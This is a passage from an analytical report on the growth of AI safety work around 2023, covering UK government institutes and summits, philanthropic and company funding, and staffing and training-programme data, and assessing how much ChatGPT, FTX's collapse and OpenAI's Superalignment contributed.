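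Even so, the absence of automated alignment from the list is only moderate evidence. The UK government said the institute would concentrate on research that companies and universities weren't doing. OpenAI was already working on automated alignment, so officials could have left it out because they knew about Superalignment.

Influence could also have come through people. Christiano had led alignment work at OpenAI before he became an adviser to the taskforce, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sunak in May. Ruling this out would require their testimony or the minutes of such meetings. Sunak's talk of "superintelligence" in October is weak evidence of influence because, although OpenAI had used the word in July, people worried about AI had used it widely since Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014.

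There is no sign that Superalignment reassured British ministers either. Four months after OpenAI set itself a deadline for solving the core of the alignment problem, the founding paper stated that the ability to build powerful systems "outpaces our ability to make them safe". Ministers went ahead with the summit and made the taskforce permanent.

### Models, experts, companies and rivals

The documentary evidence from Britain supports new models more strongly than any other cause. Ministers or officials mentioned ChatGPT when they announced the taskforce, funded it, appointed its chair and founded the institute. But a chatbot's popularity does not easily explain why the government founded a safety institute rather than, say, giving British AI companies a larger subsidy.

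Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, has pointed out that visible progress such as ChatGPT makes an AI disaster more believable but also makes falling behind a rival look more dangerous. He thought most government action so far had consisted of measures driven by the fear of falling behind, such as export controls, and measures to monitor AI closely and perhaps act later. He did not expect public fear alone to stop AI, because leaders might consider that fear mistaken and see large economic and military gains in going ahead. He thought much depended on the experts governments trusted.

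Shulman's account fits the British decisions well. The government set up the taskforce because it feared falling behind. The taskforce turned towards safety in the weeks when leading scientists and company heads were telling ministers that the danger was real. It led to an institute that tests models, which gave the government information without making anyone stop training them. Most company heads could support that, just as they could sign the extinction-risk statement but not the pause letter.

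Haydn Belfield, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, said in 2023 that groups like his had long lobbied the government about AI, pandemics and nuclear war. He wasn't sure they had become any better at it, and thought that the world had got worse. If so, their work can't explain why ministers acted in 2023 rather than 2021. It may help explain why Britain acted before other countries with the same chatbots and warnings. Britain had several research groups ready to supply experts when ministers wanted them.

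It is easy to give these groups too much credit for particular decisions. The June announcement of the summit mentioned "frontier systems". Later that summer, one think tank presented Sunak's advisers with a paper on regulating "frontier" AI, written with staff from OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft. When ministers renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, they were choosing a term the government was already using before the paper.

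Companies had plenty of access to the government, and some people advised it while working in the industry. Marc Warner, who ran the British AI company Faculty, helped write the AI Council's call for national capability. The government then quoted him praising the funding in April and the summit in June, by which time Faculty was working with OpenAI. This shows that ministers were getting advice from people whose companies might benefit, but not that Warner changed a decision.

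The clearest evidence of company influence is in how the testing worked. At the May meeting, the three company heads had promised Britain "early or priority access" to their models. Officials then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would have allowed much deeper tests. TIME reports that the companies refused, and that officials dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake. The two sides eventually agreed that the institute would test models on the companies' computers and that the companies would not keep logs of the tests. Lobbying therefore better explains why the arrangement was voluntary than why the government wanted to test models at all.

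Rivalry between countries still mattered after the turn to safety, but Britain now wanted to lead on safety as well as on AI itself. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave the aim as cementing Britain's position as "a world leader in AI safety". In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Gill credited Sunak with attempting global leadership but noted complaints about the summit's narrow guest list and focus on doom.

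The government's new interest also didn't cover every kind of AI risk. *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, published by The Record, reports that before the summit ministers dismissed an independent board of eight experts that was once meant to scrutinise how public bodies used algorithms. A count of new institutions alone would leave out such losses.

### After Bletchley

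The summit probably affected only the timing of the American executive order, since the White House was already working on it in July. The summit probably had more influence on the American institute. The order would have created work on testing standards anyway, but Harris announced the institute in London, six days after Sunak announced Britain's, and the two had almost the same name.

Some later developments would hardly have happened without the summit. Countries at Bletchley agreed to produce a report on the state of AI science, and Britain asked Bengio to lead it. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted at the time that they also planned to meet again in 2024. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, according to *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. Japan, Singapore, Canada and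 South Korea set up or named institutes that year. They might have found other ways to test AI models, but the shared name and the network suggest they were following the British and American example.

Later summits put less emphasis on safety. The Paris meeting of February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the New Delhi meeting a year later was the AI Impact Summit. If Bletchley is credited with starting the series, each later meeting adds less to its credit for safety work.

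At the time of the summit, the government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute still needed it. That promise could have been worth much more than the original £100 million, and ministers may have wanted something substantial to announce at their own summit.

Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In 2023, its planned tests had covered discrimination and other harms to society as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name and said the institute would concentrate on serious security risks, including crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. The institute still studies loss of control and now funds outside alignment research through its Alignment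 Project.

In the United States, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests models for national-security risks under voluntary agreements with companies. Its remit now also includes assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign regulation that the government considers a burden on American companies.

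## Money for AI safety research

The main philanthropic funders of AI safety research gave roughly a third less in 2023 than in 2022, mostly because one of them had gone bankrupt. Governments and AI companies promised new money that year. The big increases in philanthropic funding came in 2025 and 2026.

### Grants from 2022 to 2024

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (McAleese, 2023) has the fullest public totals, which add up grants from the funders' own databases. McAleese counted only research on reducing the risks of advanced AI, such as existential risks, and left out work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. The 2022 figures below come from the first version of the post, published in July 2023, and the later figures come from its updates.

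Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, often to individuals.

| Funder (AI safety grants, $ million) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
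| Open Philanthropy | 73 | 46 | 63.6 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 7 | 30 | 13.2 |
| FTX Future Fund | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 5 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Sum | 117 | 80.3 | 80.8 |

The sum fell by 31 percent from 2022 to 2023. The loss of the FTX Future Fund accounts for $32 million of the $37 million fall. Open Philanthropy also gave $27 million less, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund made up most of that by giving $23 million more.

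McAleese's total is higher for 2024 (about $111 million) than for 2023 ($80 million) because it includes six more sources, among them the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants. The difference therefore doesn't show that funding jumped. Even with the extra sources, the 2024 total is less than four funders gave in 2022.

Single-year totals can be misleading. Open Philanthropy often makes large grants that cover several years, such as $11 million over five years to a Berkeley research centre in 2021, and the whole sum is counted in the year of the award. The Long-Term Future Fund also gets some of its money from the two largest funders in the table, so the totals may count a little money twice.

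The apparent fall in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI safety grants in 2024 is probably mostly due to undercounting. McAleese counts $13.2 million for AI safety out of $19.9 million in grants for all causes, but Longterm Wiki's copy of the fund's website gives a total of $41 million for that year. If the same share of that total went to AI safety, the fund gave the field about $27 million in 2024, close to the 2023 figure.

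### Open Philanthropy's technical grants

A separate count, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, suggests a much steeper fall at the largest funder, Open Philanthropy. A researcher downloaded its list of grants, removed those for policy work and sorted the rest by subject, usually from the grant's name alone. Excluding evaluations, which are tests of what AI models can do, the total fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023. It was projected to fall to $10.8 million in 2024, 83 percent below 2022.

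The 2024 projection was probably too low. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* puts the organisation's 2024 commitments to technical AI safety research at roughly $50 million, about $25 million of which went to benchmarks for AI agents. The remaining $25 million or so is more than twice the projection but well below the 2023 figure. The categories don't match exactly, because the researcher's count also included training programmes, which a different team at Open Philanthropy funds.

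According to the same review, the public database was becoming a worse guide to the organisation's work because it generally left out money from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. The omitted amount may be large. Coefficient Giving now says it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, while McAleese found $63.6 million. Much of the difference may come from Coefficient Giving's broader definition, but some of it could be grants that McAleese could not see.

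Missing grants are probably not hiding a surge in 2023. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, who could see all the grants, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) that its giving to reduce global catastrophic risks "hasn't increased much yet". That category covers pandemics as well as AI. His statement is stronger evidence against a surge than for a fall of exactly 31 percent.

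The emphasis on benchmarks is one clear effect of new AI models on funding. Open Philanthropy asked for proposals on testing AI agents and forecasting the effects of language models, to understand what Berger called the "onslaught" of new models. The 2023 releases therefore changed what the largest funder paid for before they changed how much it gave.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so annual totals cannot separate the effects of the two.

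The FTX Future Fund grew very quickly after its launch in February 2022. It planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and had awarded $160 million to all causes by 1 September, according to Fortune (2022). McAleese estimated that about $32 million went to AI safety between February and August. That estimate excludes later grants, many of which the recipients had to return in the bankruptcy, and may still be too high if some of the earlier grants never arrived. The fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and wrote that they were devastated that it would probably not pay grants it had promised (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*).

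The simplest correction is to leave the Future Fund out of the table. The other three funders together gave $85 million in 2022 and $80 million in 2023, almost no change.

But FTX also affected what those funders did. Berger recalled that FTX's huge commitments had made money seem plentiful and lowered Open Philanthropy's standards for grants. As a result, it funded the purchase of Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, which it later asked the owners to sell. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy raised its standards for grants on catastrophic risks. FTX may therefore have raised Open Philanthropy's figure for 2022 and lowered its figure for 2023, so deleting one row of the table doesn't remove the confounder.

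Causes other than the collapse could, on balance, have raised or lowered giving in 2023. If the collapse reduced giving by only the Future Fund's $32 million, the other causes together reduced it by about $5 million. If the collapse reduced giving by a hypothetical $60 million, the other causes together added about $23 million. Those causes would include ChatGPT, the warnings and Superalignment. We can't tell from the totals which case is closer to the truth.

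The collapse also gave other funders a reason to give more. Open Philanthropy assumes by default that the benefits of grants grow with the logarithm of a field's total funding, which means that halving the funding doubles the value of one more dollar. It had expected the Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars eventually, and the fund's collapse cut expected funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. By this reasoning, each remaining dollar became more than twice as useful. Open Philanthropy helped some of the Future Fund's former grantees, but it did not replace the whole fund in 2023.

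Open Philanthropy's own finances were part of the reason. Its available assets fell by about half over 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped, and had recovered only half of that loss by March 2024. The decline began before FTX collapsed or ChatGPT was released. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, the organisation changed its plans midway through 2022 because of the stock market, although its total giving to all causes still rose that year. It first cut its global health funding, giving $350 million instead of the planned $500 million to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell.

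Nearly all of the $117 million in 2022 came from Moskovitz and Tuna, Tallinn, and FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. With so few donors, a change in one company's share price can affect funding more than a year of news coverage. Cryptocurrency caused some of the largest swings. McAleese's chart leaves out a $665 million cryptocurrency donation that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021, several times any annual total in the table.

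### From interest to grants

Donors who became alarmed in spring 2023 still needed time to increase their spending. Open Philanthropy's giving on catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff running those programmes had only doubled. Berger wrote that the organisation's expansion in 2023 was "more about staffing than funding". In September 2023, only one of its grantmakers worked mainly on technical AI safety.

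Open Philanthropy began reviewing how to divide its money between global health and catastrophic risks at the end of 2022. It concluded that it should aim to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough projects. It then had to hire people, ask for proposals and assess them. In its review of 2024, it said it had expanded technical safety funding too slowly, because senior staff were hard to hire and because disappointment with the results of earlier grants had made it slow to notice that better AI models were making safety research more productive.

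Berger's account of the decision to spend more is the best available evidence on what moved a major donor. His three main considerations were Open Philanthropy's reduced assets, the loss of the Future Fund and the new prominence of AI. He said AI risk was now often in the news but still attracted little other philanthropy. He thought legislation, international meetings and the new safety institutes made progress look more achievable, and he expected AI to have larger effects because it was advancing rapidly. He did not mention Superalignment or plans to automate alignment research. He had no obvious reason to hide such an influence, though a short public explanation might leave out a minor one.

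The smaller funders were short of money. In September 2023, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund estimated that the fund could use another $450,000 a month. Lightspeed Grants, a new programme largely funded by Tallinn, received about 600 applications that year, and the Nonlinear Network, which helps applicants reach several donors at once, received about 500. The applications are some evidence that more people wanted to work on AI safety, but many applicants may have been former FTX grantees or have applied to both programmes.

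Tallinn was the exception among the large donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's first round of 2023 gave about $13 million to AI safety, almost twice its total for 2022. McAleese had already reported this in July, so the increase started before Superalignment could have affected it. The fund's second round totalled $21.3 million across all causes, including $9.6 million through Lightspeed Grants (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

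The grants in that second round show some influence from the public debate. They include $20,000 for the campaign group PauseAI and about $119,000 for two projects on an AI moratorium, together less than 1 percent of the round. No grant's name mentions automated alignment, but the names are brief, and one, "Haddad Automating Experts", does not make clear what the project covers.

Money was also a cause of the surge. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety about $5.2 million in November 2022 and $4 million the following April, and in May the Center published the extinction-risk statement. Berger also credited other grantees with contributing to the Bletchley summit and the American executive order, and thought policymakers would have acted more slowly without them. As a funder, he has an interest in saying so, but the order of events is consistent with his account. Donors who had decided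 to fund AI safety before ChatGPT came out therefore deserve some of the credit given to the public warnings of 2023.

### Government and company money

The British government's £100 million was worth about $125 million, more than the $80 million the four philanthropic funders gave in 2023. If we count the whole sum in 2023, funding rises by about 75 percent from 2022 instead of falling by a third. However, ministers did not plan to spend it all in one year. Spread evenly over five years, it would add about $25 million to 2023, leaving the total below the $117 million of 2022. Ministers had also created the taskforce largely because they feared falling behind in AI.

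The US National Science Foundation (NSF) promised $10 million for AI safety research in 2023 and another $10 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of this. McAleese listed the programme in July 2023, so the two organisations had probably agreed on it before OpenAI announced Superalignment.

AI companies also spent money on their own safety teams, but we have only rough estimates of how much. McAleese estimated $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million) by multiplying the probable size of the teams at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, by about twice the researchers' salaries. The estimate is for a single point in mid-2023, so it cannot show a rise. It is also probably too low, since companies use far more computing power than the non-profits whose accounts McAleese used to estimate overheads. If Superalignment did increase alignment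 spending in 2023, much of the increase would have been in OpenAI's internal budget, where these data can't show it.

Company grants to outside researchers were new but small. On 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The fund had just over $10 million, including contributions from Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. By comparison, Microsoft had agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI that year.

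The AI Safety Fund's main purpose was to develop tests for AI models, which governments also wanted at Bletchley. Its timing suggests that the companies behind it wanted something to bring to the summit, though we have no account of how they decided to create it. Superalignment might also have encouraged the fund, since Superalignment came first and OpenAI was involved in both.

The money took a long time to reach researchers. The managers asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents in late 2024. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* appeared in 2025, after the Meridian Institute, which had been running the fund, announced that it was closing. The 11 recipients received just over $5 million, about half of the original sum. All of the fund was promised in 2023, but most of it was paid out in later years.

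### The increases of 2025 and 2026

AI safety funding did eventually surge. The table shows the funding Coefficient Giving has reported for AI and, for comparison, biosecurity. The first row covers a wider range of work than the second.

| Coefficient Giving's funding | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
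| Technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million | Not reported |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

These increases came too late to be part of the 2023 surge, as did the payments that OpenAI and the other companies promised in late 2023 but made afterwards. Both could still be delayed effects of that year. For example, Open Philanthropy's decision to spend more resulted from the review it had started in late 2022.

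Most of Coefficient Giving's stated reasons are more recent. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains that better models had made it easier to test ideas in safety research, so the main shortages were now of money and trained people. The organisation published a call for proposals in early 2025 and made more than 200 technical safety grants that year. In the letter, Berger also warned in March 2026 that the organisation's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

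Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Faster decisions contributed to the increase. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute.

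The organisation said it was acting urgently because very powerful AI might arrive within a few years. It cited rapid progress, the growth of coding agents and the fast-rising revenue of AI companies. It also expected many new donors and wanted research organisations to be ready to use their money.

Biosecurity funding provides a rough check on how much AI progress contributed to the growth in AI safety funding. Coefficient Giving's funding for AI and for biosecurity each slightly more than doubled in 2025, which suggests that some of the growth came from causes common to both, such as richer donors and faster grantmaking. The check is weak because people who worry about AI also worry that it could help someone make a biological weapon, so AI progress may have increased biosecurity funding too.

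Other donors are also giving more. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list from summer 2026, gives estimates that total about $540 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion for 2026, with some money counted twice. It includes an expected $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, for a programme that covers biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as the safety of AI models. The foundation gave nothing in this area in 2025. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $29 million to AI in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), roughly the same as in 2023.

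Governments and companies now also fund alignment research together. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund, launched in 2025, that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000 each. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024, so its interest in funding outside alignment research outlasted that programme. However, the project grew out of the UK institute, which ministers had founded for other reasons, and OpenAI is one of more than a dozen backers.

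Automated alignment has not been a prominent reason for any of these increases. In the March 2026 letter, Berger mentioned using AI labour for safety research as an example of how far a good theoretical paper can be from a funding plan.

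## Staff and hiring in AI safety

The number of people working on AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. Technical research grew at roughly the same pace as before ChatGPT, while policy and advocacy work grew much faster. It is hard to tell how much of either increase happened in 2023, and even harder to tell why people joined.

### McAleese's estimates

Both totals come from McAleese, who also compiled the grant totals for 2022 to 2024. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) updates a count he made in 2022. He guessed the number of FTEs at each organisation from its staff page, LinkedIn and published work.

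| Kind of work | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

McAleese's yearly charts show technical staff starting to climb rapidly around 2020 and non-technical staff speeding up around 2023. Nothing that happened in 2023 can have started the earlier technical climb. Events that year could still have made it steeper, but there is little sign that they did. In the forum discussion *What happened to the ‘only 400 people work in AI safety/governance’ number*, he recalled that his 2022 model had technical staff growing by 28 percent a year. Starting from 300 in 2022, that rate gives about 630 in 2025, slightly more than the 604 he counted.

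The model's own curve started lower and predicted 484 FTEs, about 120 fewer than technical research ended up with. That difference would include the combined effects of ChatGPT, the warnings, the new institutes and Superalignment, as well as staff at any organisations that McAleese had missed in 2022.

The non-technical acceleration fits a cause in 2023 better, but yearly figures can't separate a cause in March from one in July. The acceleration may also be slight, because a straight line fits the whole period from 2010 to 2025 well. Google Scholar provides some separate evidence of growth. McAleese found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest there in 2022, and by 2025 there were over 300. Some of them may have worked on it for years before listing it.

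AI as a whole was growing too. A commenter under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the AI capabilities field grew by 30 to 40 percent a year, faster than technical safety. Some of the new safety staff would probably have been hired as the industry expanded, even without warnings about extinction.

### Foundings and hires

In his yearly series, McAleese gave each organisation its 2025 size in every year since its founding, a serious flaw that he acknowledged in reply to comments. Google DeepMind therefore has 30 technical FTEs from 2010 onwards, although it was a new start-up that year. One commenter who remembered the field in 2015 estimated that it had at most 30 people then, compared with about 50 in the series.

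This makes the series a much better record of when organisations were founded than of when they hired staff. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and has 40 FTEs. If 20 of them had joined in 2023, the series would still show all 40 in 2021, so part of the growth after 2020 could be hiring after ChatGPT. The series can also overstate hiring in 2023. It counts 50 technical FTEs at the British institute that year, even though the institute must have hired many of them later.

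Comparing the 2022 and 2025 totals avoids this problem, but McAleese included more organisations in 2025. Organisations founded before 2023 have 294 of the 489 non-technical FTEs in his 2025 table, almost three times his 2022 estimate for all non-technical work. Either those organisations almost tripled their non-technical staff in three years or his 2022 estimate missed many of them. Another commenter noticed that he always revised past years upwards, and suggested that the true 2025 figure might be 50 to 100 percent higher than his.

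*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) gives one estimate from between the two dates, of about 500 technical researchers. Combined with McAleese's totals, this would mean that the field grew faster up to early 2024 than afterwards, as one would expect if the events of 2023 had drawn people in. But the retrospective mentions the figure only in passing, and it may be based on a different definition of the field from McAleese's.

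### Organisations dated to 2023

The founding dates still show which kinds of new organisation ended up with the most staff. The table totals McAleese's 2025 staff estimates by the founding year he gives for each organisation. The technical figure for 2022 includes five FTEs at a group that has since closed.

| Founded | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20 | 15 |
| 2021 | 110 | 26 |
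| 2022 | 122 | 41 |
| 2023 | 136 | 88 |
| 2024 | 83 | 96 |

Without the British institute, the technical figure for 2023 would be 86, lower than in either of the previous two years. However, newer organisations have had less time to grow, which makes 2023 look weaker than it was, and this effect is larger for 2024.

Three organisations that mainly test AI models account for 100 of the 136 technical FTEs dated to 2023: the British institute (50), METR (31) and Apollo Research (19). The other seven organisations have 36 between them.

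The origins of all three predate Superalignment. The institute grew out of the taskforce that British ministers had turned towards safety by June. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop note in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that METR was formerly called ARC Evals. Its 2023 date therefore marks a new name and status more than a new group. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, posted on 4 May, already listed Apollo among the organisations started by former participants in MATS, a programme based mainly in Berkeley that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced ones.

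The British and American government institutes also account for 35 of the 88 non-technical FTEs dated to 2023, and the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI account for another 30. Including technical staff, the two institutes have 85 of the 224 FTEs. Those jobs are due in large part to whatever led governments to found the institutes.

The technical organisations dated to 2023 grew mostly around testing, which governments wanted, but that does not explain why people took jobs there. If Superalignment drew someone into the field and the British institute later hired them, McAleese's table would count them only as institute staff dated to 2023. The table also has no category for automated alignment, so a small group working on it would be hard to spot.

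### Staff at the large companies

Superalignment would have affected staffing most directly at OpenAI, where these data are especially poor. McAleese lists OpenAI with a start year of 2016 and 15 technical FTEs. The data therefore omit anyone who joined Superalignment in 2023 and left before the 2025 count, and they count those who stayed as staff from 2016 onwards.

Commenters thought McAleese's figures for the large companies were too low, and one said DeepMind's safety team had over 40 people. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of how models work inside). He had estimated the teams' sizes partly from research agendas and papers, and accepted that he might have missed people because the companies were growing quickly.

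A newer count, in Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), is much higher, with roughly 373 people in safety-oriented roles at four companies. They made up about 3.4 percent of the companies' workforce, and around 200 of them were at OpenAI. McAleese counted only 85 technical FTEs at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind combined. Part of the gap is probably due to Olson's broader definition, which covered safety-oriented roles in general. Without a matching count from 2022, neither figure can show how much the companies' safety teams grew in 2023.

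The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives the widest estimate. It estimates that several thousand people work on major AI risks, including researchers at companies and universities, according to *Safety Research & Resources*.

### Safety papers

McAleese suspected that safety work at universities had grown faster than the new organisations he was counting, and publication data support this. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences from their titles and abstracts. They defined safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control.

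| Year | Safety papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 (yearly average) | 63 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Researchers usually submit papers several months before a conference, so they had finished nearly all of the 2023 papers before OpenAI announced Superalignment. The programme therefore explains little or none of the rise to 160. ChatGPT probably explains some of it, although a few of the 2023 conferences stopped accepting submissions before its release.

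The larger jump came in 2024, when the number of safety papers accepted by the conferences rose from 160 to about 580. The conferences accepted 35 percent more papers of all kinds that year, which alone would have raised the number of safety papers to about 216. The other 364 came from safety's growing share of accepted papers. The timing fits a delayed effect of anything that happened in 2023, including Superalignment.

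The number of safety papers rose eightfold between 2023 and 2025, probably mainly because of new models. Of all the safety papers, 94 percent relied on automated metrics, and such experiments became much easier once researchers had capable chatbots to test. Many researchers may also have switched to safety without changing jobs, so the number of people working on it did not necessarily rise eightfold.

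### Applications to MATS

MATS's application dates are the best for separating ChatGPT's effect from Superalignment's. The programme recruits twice a year, and one application period fell between the two announcements and another came after both.

| Year | Summer applicants | Applicants for the following winter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 94 | unknown | |
| 2023 | 461 | 429 | −7% |
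| 2024 | 1,184 | 878 | −26% |
| 2025 | 1,454 | 1,296 | −11% |
| 2026 | 2,210 | | |

The first figure is inferred from the 31 participants recorded in MATS's *Summer 2022* and the programme's acceptance rate of about a third that summer. The figures for 2024 onwards come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) and cover only completed applications.

MATS took applications for summer 2023 from 8 April to 7 May (MATS, 2023), after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter but two months before Superalignment. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports 461 applicants, about five times as many as the summer before. Superalignment can't have caused that rise. ChatGPT is a likely cause, but summer 2022 was the first time MATS had taken open applications, and new programmes tend to grow as people hear about them. Applications for the round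 after summer 2022 closed on 24 October 2022 (MATS, 2022), five weeks before ChatGPT came out, so the number of applicants in that round would be a much better baseline, but we don't have it.

According to MATS, 429 people applied for winter 2023–24 between 20 October and 17 November, after OpenAI had announced Superalignment. Applications fell by 7 percent, but this is weak evidence that the announcement attracted nobody, because winter applications fell by more in each of the next two years. If 2023 had followed the pattern of either year, MATS would have had between 342 and 411 winter applicants.

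The winter programme had also become less attractive. Rocket and colleagues report that MATS cut participants' pay from $40 to $30 an hour, and a rival fellowship called Astra ran at the same time. The events of summer and autumn 2023 may therefore have added a few dozen applicants. Superalignment would be only one cause of that increase, along with the extinction-risk statement and the Bletchley summit, which took place while applications were open. A change of mentors may also have affected the number of applicants, since 16 of the 23 were new.

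The type of research also changed. About a fifth of the summer projects involved one kind of interpretability, while 52 percent of the winter presentations featured interpretability research. These figures are weak evidence of what applicants wanted, because MATS chooses its mentors first and they then select applicants for their own projects.

Weekly figures from a programme that took applications throughout July 2023 would be more informative, as would a form asking applicants what had prompted them to apply. MATS did ask people interested in its summer 2023 programme how they had heard about it, and 381 answered. Kidd concluded that participants generally came from communities already interested in AI safety or effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. MATS had advertised more widely that spring, including on Rob Miles's AI safety video channels, but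 had yet to see "a massive influx" from those sources. Five months after ChatGPT's release, MATS was still recruiting mainly among people close to the field. However, how people heard about MATS doesn't show why they wanted to work on alignment, and ChatGPT may have enlarged the communities MATS drew on.

MATS also used the 80,000 Hours job board. Unlike applicant numbers, dated job advertisements could show when employers started looking for more staff, but no yearly count of the advertisements seems to be public.

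### When and why people joined

The most useful survey of alignment researchers for this purpose is *Survey for alignment researchers* (Berg, 2024), which began with a call for volunteers on LessWrong on 3 February 2024. About 125 people took part. About 40 percent had worked in alignment for at least two years, and about 75 percent for more than one. These figures suggest that about 35 percent started between early 2022 and early 2023, mostly before ChatGPT, and only about 25 percent in the year after that.

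A large increase in recruits in 2023 should have produced the opposite pattern. But the survey could have missed newcomers who did not yet read LessWrong or think of themselves as alignment researchers. Others may have spent 2023 retraining and found a job later.

Berg and colleagues asked survey respondents which research they found promising, but did not establish why respondents had joined the field. Respondents were most enthusiastic about testing models and interpretability, and less excited about "make the AI solve it" approaches, of which Superalignment was the best-known example. Automated alignment is therefore unlikely to have been the main attraction for most of this group, although people can join a field because of one idea and come to prefer another.

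AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, ran a survey in early 2021 that shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. One of the survey's organisers estimated, in a comment under *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights*, that half the respondents came from Rob Miles's audience.

When MATS asked participants in winter 2023–24 what they would have done without the programme, 24 percent said they might have done alignment research without a mentor, and 13 percent said they might have done it with one. These people had evidently already chosen the field, so MATS helped them enter it but was not why they chose it.

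*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on later interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. Asked about their motives, the professionals mentioned fear of catastrophe, a wish to use their experience on something important and, in some cases, having children. Five interviewees linked the growing number of applicants to public discussion of AI risk and to job losses in government, charities and large technology companies. Job losses are a confounder for 2023 as well, since technology companies were cutting many jobs around then. Most of the 18 professionals had come forward after reading an earlier article by the same team, so they may not be typical.

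Greater interest in AI safety does not quickly lead to more staff. One organisation in those interviews received 670 applications for a single job. MATS had 60 participants in summer 2023 and 63 the following winter, because it lacked the money and mentors for more. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd estimated that applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold each year, while the number of researchers working in the field grew 1.25-fold. In *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, Kidd (2025) passed on a growth figure of 4.7-fold a year for BlueDot Impact, another training organisation. A public call for researchers could therefore attract thousands of people and still add few FTEs, unless it came with a budget to employ them, as OpenAI's did.

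## OpenAI's Superalignment programme

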